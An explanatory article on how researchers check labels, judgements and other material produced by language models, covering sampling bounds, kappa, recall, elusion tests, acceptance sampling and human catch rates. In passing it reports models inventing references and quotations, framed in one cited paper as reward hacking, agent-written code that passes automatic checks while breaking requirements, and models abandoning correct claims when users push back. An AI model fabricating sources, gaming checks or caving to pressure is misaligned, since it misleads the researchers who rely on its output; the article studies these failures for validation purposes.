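# Human quality control of research material produced by language models: spot checks, disagreement with model ratings and the limits of automated validation

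## What do language models produce in research, and how can the output be wrong?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. If the text is a newspaper article followed by the question "Does this article describe a protest?", the most likely continuation is an answer. Researchers in the social sciences, medicine and computer science now use these models for work that they, student assistants or hired coders used to do. The models sort documents into categories, grade other models' answers, extract figures from published papers, write test questions, and sometimes draft the whole article. Any such material that a study produces or relies on is a *research artefact*.

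Language models are attractive for research because they are fast and cheap. But this also means a model can easily produce more material than anyone will ever read, so people read some of it. A *spot check* is human inspection of part of the output to judge the whole, and most quality control of model-made research material is some version of this. How much a spot check reveals depends a good deal on what the model was producing and how it went wrong.

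### From a pile of text to a published claim

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes a typical case. Students hold weekly dialogues with a simple chatbot that asks them to set a study goal, and the researchers want to know how specific each goal is. They start from a *codebook*, the written rules that human or model raters follow to assign labels. When the rules assign scores, as they do here, they are usually called a *rubric*. A goal like "Prepare for the tutorial" gets 0. A goal with some detail but a few vague terms gets 1, and one that gives the day, the number of articles to read and where to find them gets 2.

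The researchers put the rubric into a prompt, the instruction sent to the model with each dialogue. The model replies with a score, which a script extracts and writes into a table. The researchers can then use the score like any other variable. They can regress students' performance on it, report a slope and publish a claim about goal setting.

Careful teams repeat part of this loop several times before they measure the model's performance. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) recommends that people and the model label the same small sample, and that the people then discuss the disagreements, revise the codebook or the prompt, and try again. They measure performance only when the wording is final, and on texts not used in the revisions, because a score on the earlier texts would reflect how well the prompt had been fitted to them.

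Routine processing of a model's output can also introduce errors. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) screened 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 in which researchers had prompted a model to measure a social concept, covering 50 measurement tasks. Only four of the 27 papers explained how they converted the model's free text into a number or category. Researchers also handled refusals differently. One team discarded items that had triggered a content filter, while another kept prompting until the model gave a number. Filtered items probably differ from the rest, so discarding them would change the dataset before the analysis begins.

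In that collection, 47 of the 50 tasks produce labels. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for example, studied people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong. The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots do in such conversations, had a Gemini model apply them to 391,000 messages, and compared its labels with their own on 560.

Scores usually come from an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels or scores material in place of a human rater. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which measures whether models follow research integrity norms when a user pressures them not to, two LLM judges rated 21,600 responses and three people independently rated 1,000 of those. One judge failed to return a usable verdict on almost 5% of the responses, which is easy to overlook when the main reported result is an agreement rate.

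Extracted data are facts that a model pulls out of documents. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, had three models read 14,171 papers from language-technology conferences and answer questions such as whether a paper used an LLM judge. People then annotated 110 of the papers. The models missed almost nothing, and nearly all their errors were false alarms. A harder task was to list every comparison between LLM judges and human raters. People found about 14 data points per paper and the model found about four, because the software that converted the PDF files to text had lost most of the tables. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), another study of research papers, dealt with uneven extraction by testing the model on 125 hand-annotated papers and reporting only the questions on which its accuracy exceeded 0.75. This filter is sensible, but nearly a quarter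 of the answers to a reported question can still be wrong.

Models also produce inputs to a study. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, needed several wordings of each labelling prompt, so they had a reasoning model write 72 paraphrases and reviewed them by hand. Two papers in Desai and colleagues' collection used models to simulate survey participants. Models also write analysis code and complete papers, which fail in different ways.

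### How the output goes wrong

Fang and colleagues use the term *random error* for errors that scatter labels without pushing them in any particular direction. The same prompt can return a different label on a second run because a passage is ambiguous or because the software picks at random among likely continuations. *Systematic error* shifts labels in one direction, as when a model consistently scores goals slightly higher than trained people do. Averaging five runs reduces random error but does not correct systematic error.

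A systematic error can also be confined to one part of the data. In an example from Törnberg's guide, a minority group accounts for 10% of the texts and the model mislabels 30% of those. If it labels everything else correctly, the overall error rate is 3%, which most reviewers would accept.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of texts with identical content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. All 19 were less likely to label the second version professional in tone, and the share of "yes" answers was on average 77 percentage points lower. Changing first names typically shifted the labels by only a few points. The experiment did not compare models with people, so human coders might do just as badly. Törnberg worries that the usual comparison with a small set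 of human labels would probably miss the effect.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), by contrast, compares model labels with those of individual human raters in three datasets and reports fairly similar error rates across demographic groups. The largest gap was in one dataset where the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black raters and 23 to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. But these are groups of raters, and a model can match all of them about equally well and still mark down texts written in one dialect.

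Language models can also invent content, such as a reference to an article that does not exist or a quotation that appears nowhere in the transcript. In these cases, there may be no right answer that the model narrowly missed. The output can look correct, so a checker has to go back to the source. This is slow, so researchers have automated it too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a verification program and an LLM judge to tell real references from fabricated ones.

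The last kind of failure comes from a definition that doesn't suit the research question, and it can occur even if the rater applies that definition perfectly. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, separate errors in applying a definition from errors in the definition itself, using four real codebooks for identifying protests in text. The codebook for the ACLED conflict dataset requires at least three participants and excludes online protests, strikes and anything where the protesters turn violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook has no minimum size and includes both online and violent protests. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows can therefore count as a protest in one dataset and not in another. Neither codebook is wrong in general, but either can be wrong for a given question. If a researcher wants to know whether *peaceful* protest sways voters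 but uses a codebook that counts riots, human checkers with the same codebook will agree with the model even though both are measuring the wrong thing. Halterman and Keith show in simulations that a more accurate model does not remove this bias.

They also think models make the mistake easier. A human coder who meets a borderline case asks whether strikes count, while a model just returns a label. Desai and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. Researchers gave the concept as a single word or short phrase for 29 of the 50 tasks, and included detailed criteria for what to include and exclude in the prompt for only four.

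Sometimes researchers discover only afterwards that a label measures something other than what they intended. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used a model to label whether each conversation had completed the user's task. When people read a sample, they found that in many of the "incomplete" conversations the user had no concrete task and had typed something like "Hi." The researchers kept the label but reinterpreted it as a rough measure of whether the user had come with a concrete task.

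### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, a researcher has 50,000 conversation transcripts and wants to know how many show a certain behaviour. The true number is 5,000. The model flags 8,500 transcripts, of which 4,000 show the behaviour, and misses the other 1,000 that do.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model flags it | 4,000 | 4,500 | 8,500 |
| Model does not flag it | 1,000 | 40,500 | 41,500 |
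| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

*Recall*, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the rater finds, here 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the rater leaves unflagged, here 40,500 / 45,000, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 4,000 / 8,500, or 47%. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If the true labels are treated as the second rater's, raw agreement is (4,000 + 40,500) / 50,000, or 89%.

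*Cohen's kappa* takes raw agreement and subtracts what chance alone would produce. The model flags 17% of transcripts and the behaviour is present in 10%. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, they would both be "yes" on 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of the transcripts and both "no" on 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7%, which makes 76.4% agreement from luck. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond luck, as a share of the most that anyone could achieve beyond it:

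$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.764}{1 - 0.764} = \frac{0.126}{0.236} \approx 0.53$$

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

So a single table yields 90%, 89%, 80%, 53% and 47%, depending on the question. Precision is low because the behaviour is rare. A 10% error rate on 45,000 non-cases produces 4,500 false alarms, which is more than the number of correct flags. If half of the conversations showed the behaviour, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 89%. The rarity also means that mistakes do not cancel out, even if each one looks random. A researcher who simply counted flags would report that 17% of conversations show the behaviour, when the true figure is 10%.

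The 89% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never flagged anything would score 90%, with a recall and kappa of zero. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* had the same problem. Adding the LLM judge raised agreement with *blind labels* (human labels given without sight of the model's) from 46% to 96%, but a judge that called every reference real could have scored as well. A second check therefore used 150 references with a deliberately high share of fabrications, and recall and precision on the fabricated ones were both 78%. That result is decent and much more informative than the 96%, although one person supplied all the human labels.

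The running example's mix of good recall and poor precision also occurs in real data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses a model to sort conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into Asking, Doing and Expressing. The model's Expressing label had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35 when compared with one researcher's blind labels on 194 conversations. The model therefore used the label about 2.2 times as often as the researcher did in this sample (0.78 / 0.35). The study treats its figure for Expressing as a noisy upper bound.

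Published kappas vary widely. The two judges in *SciIntBench* reached about 0.86 and 0.87 against the majority view of three people. The model in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reached 0.57, close to the researchers' agreement with each other, which was 0.61 on a related measure for several raters. For the task-completion label in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the values against two annotators were 0.29 and 0.12. Raw agreement for that label was 52% and 39% on a sample stratified by label. Reweighting the sample to match the real mix of conversations raised the estimates to 72% and 81%, without any change to the labels.

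The table has a column for the truth, which no real study has. Researchers instead use *reference labels*, which they treat as correct whatever their source. These are mostly *human labels*, which people assigned and which may be wrong.

### How often researchers check

Model labelling spread quickly after 2023, when Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers (people paid small sums online for small tasks) at labelling text. The use of LLM judges began to grow quickly at about the same time. In the papers on text generation that Yang and colleagues analysed, the share using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. By then, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%.

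Those early comparisons used public datasets, whose answers may have been in the model's training data. Pangakis and Wolken, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, avoided this by running GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from 11 password-protected datasets. The labels were generally good, but quality varied widely between tasks, even within one dataset. Researchers therefore can't rely on accuracy figures from other studies and have to check the model on their own task.

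Much of the published advice skips validation. Baumann and colleagues, whose main experiments test how label errors change a study's conclusions, also reviewed the literature from January 2022 to early March 2025. They narrowed 1,592 search results to 93 papers that test models on social science labelling or give guidance on it. Of these, 85 recommended using models, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did not address validation. Only four papers raised the possibility that label errors could lead to false conclusions. Most of the 93 papers are about the method, so the counts describe the advice researchers were getting more than what they did. The review excluded papers with fewer than three citations a year, so the advice it covers was being read.

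Validation looks more common in the top social science journals, where Desai and colleagues found some attempt at it for 42 of their 50 tasks. That count includes comparisons with other software, and only 30 tasks had a comparison with data from people. Rates are lower in computer science, though by a stricter count that includes only validation against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) covers 67 papers on measuring a model's confidence in its own answers. In 61 of them an automated judge decided which answers were correct, and only 14 of those 61 validated the judge against people. Yang and colleagues report that 16% of 2025 papers validated an LLM judge against human evaluation, which is roughly a third of the papers that used one. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13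 had no human expert involved in validating the judge and another 21 had between one and four.

A study may count as validated even if people checked very little of its data. In one case that Desai and colleagues describe, humans labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts. If the feature they were labelling were as common as the behaviour in the running example, a random sample of 50 posts would contain about five true cases.

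## How much does a spot check of a given size show?

How much a spot check shows depends mostly on how the researchers chose the items and how many they read, and hardly at all on the total number of items. It therefore matters less than it seems that 50 posts are less than a tenth of one percent of 68,000.

In a random sample, chance alone decides which items people read, and every item has a known probability of selection. A researcher can therefore use the items people read to draw conclusions about the ones nobody read. A dozen good outputs chosen because they are at the top of the file, or because they look odd, cannot establish an upper limit on the error rate in the rest. The top of a file often comes from a single month or source, and odd-looking outputs are not typical. Reading such outputs can still be useful, since one invented quotation proves that the model invents quotations,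 and strange cases are a good way to find gaps in a codebook.

### Samples with no errors, and samples with some

Suppose people read 50 random labels from the corpus of 50,000 transcripts and find nothing wrong. If the model mislabels a share *p* of the corpus, a random label is right with probability 1 − *p*, and 50 in a row are right with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. At an error rate of 10% that would happen about once in 200 tries, so the clean sample is strong evidence against 10%. At 5% it would happen about once in 13, which is unlucky but not absurd. The usual convention is to rule out only those error rates that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

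$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is no higher than 5.8%, which still leaves room for 2,900 wrong labels.

| Random labels read, all correct | Highest error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong labels possible among 50,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,480 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 94 |

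Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answers. The size of the corpus makes little difference. If it had held only 1,000 transcripts, a clean sample of 50 would still have allowed up to 56 errors, or 5.6%. The bound assumes that checkers recognise every error they see. If they catch only four in five, the bound for a clean sample of 50 rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

Most checks do find errors. For these, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It applies the same reasoning in both directions. If people find *k* errors in *n* items, the upper limit is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

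$$P(X \le k;\; n, p_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \ge k;\; n, p_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025$$

Here *X* is the number of errors in the sample. It follows a binomial distribution when the corpus is much larger than the sample. Any statistics package will solve the two equations.

The model in the running example gets 5,500 labels wrong (4,500 false alarms and 1,000 misses), which is 11%. A random sample of 100 would contain about 11 errors, and the exact interval for 11 in 100 is 5.6% to 18.8%, or 2,800 to 9,400 wrong labels. For 44 errors in 400, the interval is roughly 8% to 14.5%, so halving the width takes about four times the reading.

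Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Klie and colleagues advise against it because it performs badly when the error rate is close to zero. If a sample of 50 labels contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's error rate is exactly zero.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of dataset papers, found that only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items and the median reported error rate was 6%. A paper with those figures would have a confidence interval of about 3% to 10% for its error rate.

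### Rare cases and the discarded pile

In the running example, the model flagged 8,500 transcripts. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about 47 real cases, which gives a fair estimate of the model's precision. The sample can't be used to estimate how many real cases the model missed, because it contains only flagged transcripts. It would look the same whether the model had missed 1,000 cases, as it did here, or 10,000.

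In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20% on average, according to Grossman and Cormack (2020) in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. But 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, so the search looked excellent to them.

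People therefore have to read unflagged items too, where cases are rare. The 1,000 missed transcripts are 2.4% of the 41,500 that the model left unflagged. A random sample of 100 contains two or three of them on average, and about 9% of such samples contain none (0.976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09). A researcher who drew a sample with none could rule out only a miss rate above 3%, or about 1,200 transcripts.

Quoting a "±2% margin of error" makes this worse. In legal document review, a sample of about 2,400 has become customary because it supposedly estimates anything to within 2%. Grossman and Cormack point out that this means 2% of the whole collection. In a corpus of 50,000 transcripts, that is plus or minus 1,000, as many as the model missed. The exact interval is narrower for rare things, but finding 48 cases in a sample of 2,400 still gives a range from 1.5% to 2.65%.

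Reviewers in litigation call their check of the discarded pile an *elusion test*. Each side has to hand over the relevant documents, often from a collection of millions, and software decides which ones a lawyer will ever see. The team draws a random sample from the documents that the software discarded and reads it. *Elusion* is the share that turn out to be relevant after all. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, advise teams to decide beforehand what result would send them back to work. If elusion stays below that limit, and reviewers see no pattern in what the software missed, the team can stop. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.)

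Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, can be low even when recall is poor. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software discards 900,000 documents with an elusion of 5%, which means 45,000 relevant documents are lost and recall is only 55%. Grossman and Cormack call elusion useless on its own. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion of 1%.

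Estimating recall requires a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged items. ACEDS, a trade association for e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone, which covers only unflagged items, can overestimate recall. In the running example, a researcher who counts all 8,500 flags as cases found, and adds the 1,000 missed, gets a recall of 8,500 / 9,500, or 89%. The true figure is 80%, because more than half of the flags are false alarms.

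Grossman and Cormack's own protocol draws 400 documents from those the team plans to hand over, 400 from those that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 from those that the software discarded. An expert then labels all 2,400 in shuffled order without knowing which pile each came from. The discard pile gets the largest sample because relevant documents should be rarest there. If none turns up in the 1,600, they conclude that at most 0.23% of the pile is relevant. (The table above has 0.19% because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.)

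In the running example, a sample of 400 flagged transcripts would contain about 188 real cases, and a sample of 1,600 unflagged ones would contain about 39. Scaling up gives roughly 4,000 cases found and 1,000 missed, so the estimated recall is 80%. The uncertainty in the unflagged sample alone gives a range of 74% to 85%. Getting even this 11-point range takes reading 2,000 transcripts, which is probably the main reason so few studies report recall with an interval.

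Blind random samples are also useful for comparing search methods. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) used them this way in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, and argue that the comparison is fair even though the assessors sometimes err. Any single recall figure still depends on how good the assessors were.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A team that labels transcripts in batches may only want to decide whether each batch is good enough to use, without estimating its error rate. Klie and colleagues propose borrowing *acceptance sampling* from buyers of manufactured goods, such as the US military, which used it to check equipment on delivery. People inspect *n* random items and accept the batch if no more than *c* are wrong.

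To choose *n* and *c*, the team names an error rate it is happy with, $p_a$, and a higher one it cannot tolerate, $p_r$. It also sets α, the risk it will take of rejecting a good batch, and β, the risk of accepting a bad one. The plan has to satisfy

$$P(X \le c;\; n, p_a) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad P(X \le c;\; n, p_r) \le \beta$$

In the more relaxed of the two settings that Klie and colleagues try, the acceptable error rate is 2%, the intolerable rate is 5%, α is 5% and β is 20%. For a large batch, a checker can meet these requirements by reading 226 items and accepting the batch if they contain no more than 8 errors. This plan accepts a batch with 2% errors 96% of the time, one with 3.5% errors about 60% of the time, and one with 5% errors just under 20% of the time. A batch from the model in the running example, which has an 11% error rate, would almost certainly be rejected.

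People can save effort by checking one item at a time and stopping once the error count is enough to accept or reject the batch. Klie and colleagues calculate that the best version of this method needs about half as many items as estimating the error rate with similar guarantees. The saving is largest when the batch is clearly good or clearly bad. They also simulated the plans on two public datasets with known errors. In CoNLL-2003, where 6.4% of the sentences contain a wrong label, the plans rejected almost every sample. In the IMDB film reviews, where 2.0% of the labels are wrong, a strict plan (1% acceptable, 3% intolerable) gave inconclusive results, while the relaxed plan accepted most samples.

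Informal rules are acceptance plans too, but usually nobody has calculated their risks. "Read 50 and go ahead if they are all right" means *n* = 50 and *c* = 0. This rule rejects a model with a 1% error rate about four times in ten and passes a model with a 5% error rate about once in 13. If the team changes the prompt after every failure and checks a fresh 50, a model whose error rate stays at 5% despite the changes has a 55% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

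A model can also meet a limit on the overall error rate while missing every rare case. If only 1% of transcripts showed the behaviour, a model that flagged nothing would pass the 226-item plan almost every time. The flagged and unflagged transcripts therefore need separate error limits.

### Choosing where to look

In a *simple random sample*, every item has the same chance of selection. If people read 200 of the 50,000 transcripts, about 34 will be flagged, and 16 of those will be real cases. The exact interval for precision is then 30% to 65%. A *stratified sample* divides the corpus into groups and draws at random within each. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, the interval for precision narrows to 37% to 57%, but people read 100 unflagged transcripts instead of about 166.

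Among the legal experts, Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most final checks, while Grossman and Cormack prefer strata. The choice hardly matters for estimating recall in the running example. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain about 200 real cases and would also put recall between roughly 74% and 85%. Strata are most useful when the researcher cares about a label so rare that a simple random sample would contain only a few examples.

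A *targeted* check samples transcripts that are likely to be mislabeled. Suppose a second model labels the same corpus and disagrees with the first on 6,000 transcripts. The first model is wrong on 3,600 of these, and on 1,900 of the 44,000 transcripts where the models agree. Reading 200 disputed transcripts would turn up about 120 errors, compared with about 22 in 200 random ones. The targeted check is therefore clearly better for correcting labels or improving a codebook.

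It is a terrible estimate of the error rate, though. If people read 200 disputed transcripts and 100 undisputed ones, they will find about 124 errors in 300, or 41%, when the true rate is 11%. The remedy is to weight each group by its share of the corpus. Disputed transcripts are 12% of the total and have an error rate of 60%. The others are 88%, and 4 errors in 100 is 4%:

$$0.12 \times 60\% + 0.88 \times 4\% \approx 10.7\%$$

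That is close to the truth, but most of the uncertainty now comes from the 100 undisputed transcripts, each of which stands for 440 others. The exact interval for 4 in 100 runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 16%. If people had read only disputed transcripts, no weighting could have rescued the estimate, since they would have no idea how often both models were wrong together. (Statisticians have more elaborate ways of combining a small random sample with a large number of model labels, but those too need a known chance of selection for every item.)

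Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, built a dataset from targeted checks at the language-learning company Duolingo. They started with about 195,000 short texts and noisy human labels for nine attributes of the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a child, a parent or a vegetarian. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled part of the corpus, and the researchers selected roughly two texts where it disagreed with the old labels for every one where it agreed. People then relabelled the selected texts without seeing the model's answers. The researchers tested four models on the resulting dataset, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came first on five of the nine labels.

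Gao and colleagues note a "possible circularity" in choosing items by one model's disagreements and then testing that model on them. It is unclear whether this raises or lowers Claude's score, because the selection gathered both its mistakes, where the old label was right, and its successes, where the relabelling sided with Claude. The mistakes made Claude look worse, but the successes were on texts that the other models may have got wrong. For the public part of the dataset, they report results for GPT-4.1, which had no role in the selection.

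The selection also affects how the scores should be interpreted. For the label "child", no model got above 0.44 on the selected texts in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but F1 was above 0.7 on the larger test set they came from. The old human labels often had a recall of around 0.5 on the selected texts. Because these texts were deliberately enriched with disputes, the original annotators probably missed a smaller share of the correct labels in the corpus as a whole. Gao and colleagues describe the dataset as a challenging benchmark rather than an unbiased sample, which seems right.

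### Errors that come in clusters

All these calculations treat each item checked as independent evidence. That assumption holds when people sample items individually from the whole corpus, even if neighbouring items are similar. It fails when they sample whole documents and check every item inside, which is tempting because reading the context takes most of the effort. A model that has misinterpreted a transcript has probably mislabelled several messages in it, so the tenth message checked adds less evidence than the first.

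A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of items read per document, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within a document, from 0 (no more than across documents) to 1 (a document's items are all right or all wrong). If people read 10 messages in each of 30 transcripts and ρ is 0.3, their 300 messages give about as much information as 81 independent ones. If they found no errors, they could rule out error rates above 3.6%, compared with 1% for 300 independent messages. Klie and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling larger units. For example, when the task is to mark names in text, they sample whole sentences and count a sentence as wrong if any name in it is wrong.

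Reusing the same prompts can also limit what a spot check shows. A researcher who generates 3,000 answers from 30 questions can estimate the error rate among those answers from a random sample. But a claim about how the model answers questions in general would rest on only 30 questions, and reading more answers to them will not help much.

### Some checks from 2026

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots give different advice depending on the user's name. They sent three models the same 27 questions under Chilean names that suggest different genders and social classes. One LLM judge scored the answers for technicality and another for helpfulness, both from 1 to 5. People checked 198 answers, a random 5% sample stratified by topic and user attribute, with three ratings per answer. The rank correlation between the LLM and human ratings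 was 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

With 198 answers, the helpfulness correlation is probably between 0.30 and 0.53, so the judge's ratings were related to people's ratings. The study's most interesting results are narrower. In questions about employment, the judge rated answers to users with high-status names as more helpful, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Each of the nine topics had only about 22 checked answers, and with 22 answers a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with no relation. People would have to rate about 230 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. The check also could not show whether the judge favours the style of answer that high-status users get, although the judge saw the answers without the names, which removes the most obvious route for such a bias.

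All 198 answers came from GPT-4o mini. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' reliability on the other two models is therefore unknown, and a bigger sample from GPT-4o mini would not have changed that.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, checked a smaller fraction of their data but learned more from the check. They studied how 14 models reply when a user disputes an answer, and used an LLM judge to label 32,340 replies. An expert labelled a stratified random sample of 320, or 1%, and another expert independently labelled 100 of those. The judge and the first expert agreed on 71% of the sample about whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. The confidence interval is roughly 66% to 76%, which is narrow enough to show that the four-way label is not very reliable.

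The experts agreed with each other on 69% of the 100 replies with two human labels. The categories are therefore hard for people as well, which helps to explain why the judge sometimes disagreed with the experts. The difference between the judge's 71% agreement and the experts' 69% is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so it doesn't show that the judge is as good as a second expert.

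The check shows very little about rare labels. The judge labelled 1.5% of replies "replaced", so a sample of 320 should contain about five of them. Even if all five were right, up to 45% of the "replaced" labels could be wrong. And if the expert found no missed cases among the other 315, there could still be about 300 in the full dataset, on top of the 485 that the judge labelled. The finding that models rarely replace their claim is safe, but the 1.5% figure is much less certain. Stratifying the sample by the judge's label, with about 50 replies labelled "replaced", would have taken little extra work.

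Comparisons between models have a similar limit, because the sample contains only about 23 replies from each. Even if all 23 labels for a model were right, the error rate across all its labels could still be as high as 12%. Errors at that rate would not explain the gap between GPT-5.2, which abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and DeepSeek 7B, which did so in 40%, but they matter when models are only a few points apart.

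Alnasser and colleagues also estimated how often the original answers to factual questions were correct. Two LLM judges rated 95.5% and 96.6% of 980 answers as correct, and a manual check of 50 was consistent with this. At those rates, about two of the 50 answers would be wrong. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 50 runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, so a check that found two errors would also be consistent with an error rate of 10%. The judges marked about 44 and 33 answers as wrong. People could have read all of these, at most 77, and drawn the random 50 from the answers that both judges rated as correct.

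## Do people notice the errors in what they check?

Suppose someone checks 200 random labels from the corpus of 50,000 transcripts and finds 6 that are wrong. The obvious estimate of the error rate is 3%. But if this checker notices only 60% of the errors in front of them, the sample probably contained 10 errors, and the better estimate is 5%:

$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{\text{errors found} / \text{labels read}}{\text{catch rate}} = \frac{6/200}{0.6} = 5\%$$

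The *catch rate* is the share of errors that a checker notices. If it is 0.6, finding 6 errors in 200 labels gives an estimated error rate of 5% instead of 3%, or 2,500 wrong labels in the whole corpus instead of 1,500. Dividing by 0.6 also widens the exact interval from 1.1%–6.4% to roughly 2%–11%. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes the same problem in institutions such as patent offices, where the number of errors observed depends on both the error rate and the catch rate, so a low count can come from good work or from poor checking.

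The formula assumes that the checker never rejects a correct label. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct labels, about 2 of the 6 "errors" are false alarms and the estimate falls to 3.4%. Rechecking the six rejected labels would fix this with little work. Missed errors are harder to deal with because nobody knows where they are.

A 60% catch rate is optimistic for some tasks. Biro and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the draft contained a false statement or left something out. At a catch rate of 30%, finding 6 errors in 200 items would imply a true error rate of 10%.

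### Silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people miss errors in code written by an AI agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. For example, one program that was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality.

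They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%), although they did some checking of their own in 65. In 23 tasks the checking was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people respectively. The rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% reflects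 which defects the researchers chose as much as how carefully participants checked.

### Seeing the model's answer first

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their judgement towards a suggestion they have already seen. It is strongest when the suggestion is plausible, as a language model's labels nearly always are.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, with a codebook of 20 themes. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

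The unaided crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. Crowds that could see GPT-4's labels chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on the format. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

Showing people a model's suggestions is a serious problem for validation, because it can raise the model's score without any change in its labels. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from people working unaided, its average F1 was 0.47. Against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, the same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.79. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. The unaided crowd found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of the personal motives in the codebook. With GPT-4's suggestions, the crowd found 19, and the motive became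 the joint second most common.

The suggestions did not save time either. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per quotation, while those who saw suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions did report more confidence in their answers.

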